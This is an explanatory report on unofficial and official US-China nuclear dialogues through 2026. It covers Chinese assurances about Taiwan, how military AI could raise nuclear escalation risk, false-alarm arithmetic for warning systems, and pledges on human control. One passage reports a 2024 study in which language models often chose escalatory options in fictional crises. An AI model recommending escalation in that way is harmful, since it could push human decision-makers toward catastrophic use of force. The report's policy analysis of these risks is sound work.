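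Santoro concluded that Washington would probably remain undecided, and that indecision might be the worst of its options. He also noted that mutual vulnerability increasingly involves hypersonic weapons, cyber operations and space, but he limited the study to nuclear forces and left the wider subject to future research.

### From diagnosis to problem-solving

In December 2022 Santoro published a plan for reviving the unofficial talks. He thought the old dialogue had been good at explaining disagreements but poor at reducing them. Participants had rarely tried to solve a problem together outside the tabletop exercises. He wanted co-chairs to control the discussion more tightly and sponsors to pay for studies that Americans and Chinese would write jointly, so that each meeting could begin with possible solutions. Pacific Forum had produced such a study in 2012 with an American company and the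 China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

Santoro chose three main subjects: strategic stability, including mutual vulnerability; escalation and crisis management; and realistic forms of arms control. He linked escalation to fast technological change, meaning new offensive and defensive weapons and new domains of conflict, but did not name artificial intelligence. He also recommended some work on North Korea, on preventing nuclear use in Ukraine and on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear materials and facilities, where cooperation was easier. One nuclear security dialogue, begun in 2018, did survive, and in January 2024 experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) met Chinese counterparts near Beijing.

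The plan's goal is official talks, and it says reviving the unofficial ones would be "almost pointless" without urgency about reaching that goal. That is a demanding standard, because the earlier series had the same goal and failed to reach it in 15 years. Joint research could give officials better material, but it would not remove China's reasons for staying away. A further difficulty, which Santoro himself identifies, is that Americans like to settle practical crisis procedures at the working level, whereas China wants leaders to resolve the underlying political issues first.

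### Shanghai, March 2024

The US and Chinese governments held official nuclear arms talks in November 2023, but these soon stalled. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, a senior US arms control official, told Congress that China had not responded to American proposals for reducing nuclear risk. Between those dates, unofficial talks resumed in a hotel conference room in Shanghai. The public account is Reuters' *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024), published that June.

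About half a dozen Americans, including former officials and scholars, attended the two-day meeting. The Chinese delegates were scholars and analysts, several of them former People's Liberation Army officers. Santoro organized the American side and was the main source for the Reuters story. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another American delegate, corroborated his description. The Chinese delegates and China's defense ministry did not respond to Reuters.

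The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. A Pentagon report of October 2023 raised the same concern, stating that China would consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat there threatened Communist Party rule. According to Santoro, the Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win a conventional fight without nuclear weapons. Reuters presented this as an assurance that China would not resort to nuclear threats.

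The Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, and the Chinese delegates reportedly answered that they were confident of winning, which did not fully answer the question. The delegates also did not set policy, and even a sincere and well-informed delegate in 2024 could not commit a leader facing military disaster years later. Logan had described a long-standing divide in China between the strategists who meet foreigners and the military operators who have more say over nuclear matters. A State Department spokesperson made a similar point to Reuters, saying such talks could be "beneficial" but were no substitute for talks with officials who can speak with authority on closely held subjects.

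The delegates' other statements should be read with the same caution. They said China still held to no first use and a minimum deterrent, and did not want parity with the United States. Santoro summarized their position as "business as usual". By then the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, an increase of more than 20 percent in two years. The delegates would not discuss details of the modernization. Chinese participants had given much the same reassurance in 2017, before the silos appeared.

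The meeting is better evidence of what Chinese specialists feared. They repeatedly questioned whether China's weapons would survive a first strike, and blamed China's build-up on stronger US alliances and improved US missile defenses and surveillance. One delegate cited studies suggesting that China's second-strike capability was still inadequate. The complaints were similar to those in the earlier dialogue but focused more on surveillance. The report of the talks does not mention artificial intelligence, which Presidents Biden and Xi addressed that November.

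Santoro said both sides were frustrated but saw reason to continue, and more discussions were planned for 2025. His report on the meeting went to the US government and was not for publication, so outsiders cannot compare the press account with a fuller record, although they can for several earlier rounds.

### Technology work with allies and partners

Pacific Forum also developed separate work on technology with friendly countries. This included a US-Japan project on 21st-century technologies (Nagoya, March 2020), US-Singapore technology dialogues in 2021 and 2022, a US-Japan Cyber Forum in February 2023, and Cyber ASEAN, named for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in March 2024. By October 2022, the institute listed Mark Manantan as director for cybersecurity and critical technologies.

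The names of these programs suggest a focus on cyber security and technology policy. They do not show whether participants discussed artificial intelligence, and none refers to nuclear weapons. Links to these programs are also hard to find in the nuclear program's work. Brown and Santoro both called in 2022 for more attention to technology and escalation. Neither drew on the Japanese or Singaporean projects, even though Japan's security depends on how a US-China crisis would unfold.

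## Missiles, artificial intelligence and confidence-building measures, 2024 to 2026

Pacific Forum's (2025) papers on nuclear risk deal with missiles, alliances and Chinese promises, and its summaries of them do not mention artificial intelligence. In *Keeping One at Arm's Length*, Collin Koh, a naval analyst based in Singapore, draws on Chinese military writings to explain how the PLA would try to deter or delay American intervention in the western Pacific.

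Koh describes two kinds of attack that would support each other. China would try to disable the networks that US forces use to find targets, share information and give orders, by destroying equipment or by other means, such as jamming. It would also strike important American military assets, particularly on Guam, a US island territory, to slow the arrival of reinforcements. The aim would be to isolate the fighting west of the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China's growing arsenal includes hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course, so defenders have less time to react and more difficulty predicting the missiles' path.

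Koh also finds that the PLA would struggle to sustain a campaign beyond the First Island Chain and might not be able to carry out the whole plan. His sources are better evidence of what Chinese officers study than of what political leaders would order.

Even a successful campaign of this kind would carry nuclear risk, as Americans in the earlier dialogue warned when discussing satellite strikes. In a 2025 paper on the South China Sea, Olli Pekka Suorsa treats the use of weapons of mass destruction there as unlikely but destabilizing, and recommends making American forces better able to survive an attack.

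Two other authors emphasize different aspects of Chinese promises. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, criticizes Beijing's proposal for a no-first-use treaty among the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. He thinks it could encourage conventional attacks by reducing the fear of nuclear escalation, and that China's real aim is to distract from its own build-up. Karla Mae Pabeliña uses game theory to study the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty. She argues that China improves its reputation by signaling that it will sign, while Washington loses credibility in the region by refusing to change its position on assurances to states without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a promise can improve China's reputation even if it requires little of China.

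### The Bangkok workshop

Pabeliña also contributed to a 2025 volume that Santoro edited, based on a Pacific Forum workshop in Bangkok. She finds that Southeast Asian governments largely reject the logic of nuclear deterrence, focus on disarmament and have reacted quietly to China's nuclear modernization. She warns outsiders against forcing the region into nuclear debates.

The region is divided on other security questions. Ngo Di Lan, who compares eight countries, places Vietnam and the Philippines closer to the United States on security, Cambodia and Laos closer to China, and Indonesia and Malaysia in between. Santoro writes that people in the region nonetheless see a growing risk of crisis and conflict, including nuclear conflict.

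These specialists are few and don't speak for governments, but their views suggest a difficulty for Pacific Forum, whose nuclear dialogues have mostly been about how to make deterrence more stable. A proposal to prevent accidents would probably get more support in Southeast Asia than one that starts by accepting deterrence.

### Artificial intelligence at the 2026 events

Artificial intelligence was more prominent at the institute's events. The agenda of Pacific Forum's *2026 Honolulu Defense Forum* (2026), held from January 11 to 13, includes a panel chaired by Chris Murphy, the AI technical director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The panelists included executives from Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI systems to the Pentagon. Another session, "Accelerating Autonomous Systems Integration", featured drone and weapons makers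 and a German admiral.

Space was also prominent. Pacific Forum's *HDF 2026 Conference Highlights* (2026) lists a session in which General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, spoke among the main events of the first day. The agenda and highlights name the speakers but do not record their arguments. The guest list suggests, though, that the forum was mainly interested in getting AI to military users.

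On March 17, the institute hosted Mark Kennedy, a former US congressman who directs New York University's Development Research Institute. Pacific Forum's announcement, *Honolulu International Forum featuring Mark Kennedy* (2026), said that AI is shortening decision times and changing deterrence. It argued that stability would depend on whether allies could deploy compatible technology, infrastructure and industrial capacity on a large scale, with Taiwan at the center of the effort.

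"Stability" here seems to mean a strong allied deterrent, which can conflict with crisis stability. Allied systems that work well together could discourage China from attacking, but if they also let allies find and hit targets faster, China would have more reason to fear for its missiles and less time to decide how to respond.

### How military AI could raise nuclear risk

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines this danger more directly. It concentrates on AI outside nuclear weapon systems, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites, for example, are designed to detect both kinds of attack. If one state used AI in a cyberattack on such a satellite, the victim might respond as if its nuclear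 deterrent were under attack.

One way AI could lead to nuclear use is by leaving leaders on both sides less time to catch a mistake. It can speed up the detection of threats and the choice of responses, which may push an opponent to act faster too. Chernavskikh and Palayer think the danger is greatest for countries such as Russia and the United States, which keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China usually stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, so it would take longer to act on a false warning.

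That reassurance may not last. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also from SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that fear of falling behind could lead a state to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. They also report that AI could have the opposite effect by detecting an attack sooner and giving leaders more time. The effect of earlier detection depends on whether a government uses the extra minutes to check the warning or to act on it.

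AI can also influence decisions through advice. Military decision-support systems organize information, predict events or recommend actions, often without showing how they reached a conclusion. Users tend to accept this output too readily, especially when time is short, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Even a system that recommends nothing can push a leader toward action through its wording or the information it displays. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises, though the result may not hold for today's much more capable models. The lack of evidence is harder to overcome because, as Su and colleagues point out, there have been few nuclear crises for a model to learn from.

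The third route involves second-strike forces. AI can help a state combine sensor data to find mobile missiles and submarines, and can guide weapons toward them. As in the earlier 100-missile example, even a small gain in finding missiles could leave a weaker state unable to retaliate.

Chernavskikh and Palayer think large, varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker must still destroy hardened silos, submarines and airbases after finding them. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may be more vulnerable. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's build-up. The US-China talks best support this link, since Chinese delegates in Shanghai in 2024 already worried about American surveillance and whether their missiles would survive.

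John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more worried about influence that leaders do not notice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he finds no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making, but considers its spread into neighboring systems "all but certain". A president could then receive an intelligence assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Because that command is responsible for US nuclear forces, his statement makes it hard to draw a firm line between nuclear and neighboring uses.

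### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

Nearly all of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it classifies almost every event correctly, because real nuclear attacks are extremely rare compared with the harmless events that might resemble them.

Suppose that a system examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, such as rocket launches and sensor faults, and that a real attack occurs once in 100 years, so that one event in a million is an attack. Suppose also that the system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for only 0.1 percent of harmless events. Over a century it will almost certainly detect the one attack, but it will also give about 1,000 false alarms, or ten a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

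The table shows how that chance changes under other assumptions. All the numbers are hypothetical, and each row covers a million events.

| Assumed case | Real attacks | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 | 0.1% | About 1 | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Peacetime, system 100 times less prone to false alarms | 1 | 0.001% | About 1 | About 10 | 9% |
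| Peacetime, two independent systems must agree | 1 | 0.0001% | About 1 | About 1 | 50% |
| Severe crisis, original system | 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 999 | 50% |

If AI made the system 100 times less prone to false alarms, 10 of every 11 alarms would still be false. Requiring a second system to confirm each alarm helps more, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. Two systems that rely on the same AI model, or on models trained on the same data, may fail together, and the second alarm would then add little information.

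The last row represents a severe crisis in which one suspicious event in 1,000 is an attack. The same alarm is therefore much more likely to be real than in peacetime, but it is still as likely to be false as true. Leaders would have to judge it when they were most afraid, perhaps with only minutes to decide.

Human judgment mattered in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report them as an attack. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a system issues a warning, but the system will then miss more real attacks. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push governments toward more automation.

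### What Biden and Xi agreed

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan calls this a nonbinding consensus and an important beginning. The wording means that a computer should not order a launch, but it does not clearly cover the warnings, intelligence and recommendations that reach a leader beforehand, where false alarms and automation bias would arise.

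In 2022 France, Britain and the United States had gone further, promising human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, though they did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's later declaration on military AI included similar language, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. Governments evidently find it easier to promise that a human will make the decision than to specify how much of the preparation a machine may do.

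"Human control" also lacks a shared definition. A human in the loop usually has to approve a machine's action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. Su and colleagues find that countries differ over which arrangement counts as control and over what NC3 includes. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, while the American definition covers much more infrastructure. American and Chinese specialists in the earlier dialogue needed four or five years to agree on basic nuclear terms, so agreeing on these definitions may also take time.

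### Later proposals

Specialists have since suggested several ways to fill these gaps:

| Measure | Author | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotlines and rules for notification | SIPRI | Misreading an action that involved AI |
| Training for users and cross-checks against separate sources | SIPRI | Too much trust in a system's output |
| Several human approvals before any nuclear use | SIPRI | A technical or human error at one point |
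| Clearer definitions of which nuclear functions need human oversight | Su and colleagues | Different meanings of "human control" |
| Talks to identify the features of AI that each side finds destabilizing | Su and colleagues | Guesswork about what the other side fears |
| Disclosure of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options | Shanahan | Leaders who do not know that AI shaped the advice |

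None of these proposals comes from Pacific Forum. Some of the measures in Brown's 2022 program for the institute, such as hotlines, would reduce the same risks, but he did not design them for AI. A government could adopt the training, approval and disclosure measures on its own, but hotlines and shared definitions need the other side's agreement.

Perry World House (2026), a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. In response to the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, it argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. This is plausible for weapons and warning systems, which take years to change, but less convincing for text-based assistants, which an intelligence office can start using in weeks.

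### Santoro in Tokyo

Traditional nuclear diplomacy had weakened by then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States was also planning Golden Dome, a much larger missile defense system of the kind Chinese participants had long feared.

On January 19, 2026, Santoro discussed Pacific Forum's unofficial dialogue with China at a meeting in Tokyo hosted by a center of the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a foreign policy think tank. According to JIIA's summary, *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), the American side was concerned with whether China's stated nuclear policy still matched its new capabilities, while the Chinese side wanted the two countries to address deeper problems in their relationship before discussing arms control.

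The summary does not mention AI, but Beijing could apply the Chinese condition to AI measures as well. Official diplomacy later in the year suggests that it did not do so, at least for AI incidents.

### Official talks in 2026

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of the year in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

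The two governments described the result differently. The Chinese statement said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American one used the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged, so she judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

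A channel helps only if both governments are willing to use it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report of his speech. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

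Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the promise is broader than the one from Lima because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, because "involved" could mean less than "control" and Bessent did not explain which operations count as major.

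Beijing instead emphasized a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Its foreign ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for this relationship but gave no details, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The phrase revives the broad Chinese sense of strategic stability.

Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no date for the talks and does not mention AI. It leaves open whether an AI error in a nuclear warning system would be handled through the new nuclear dialogue, the AI incident channel or the military crisis lines.
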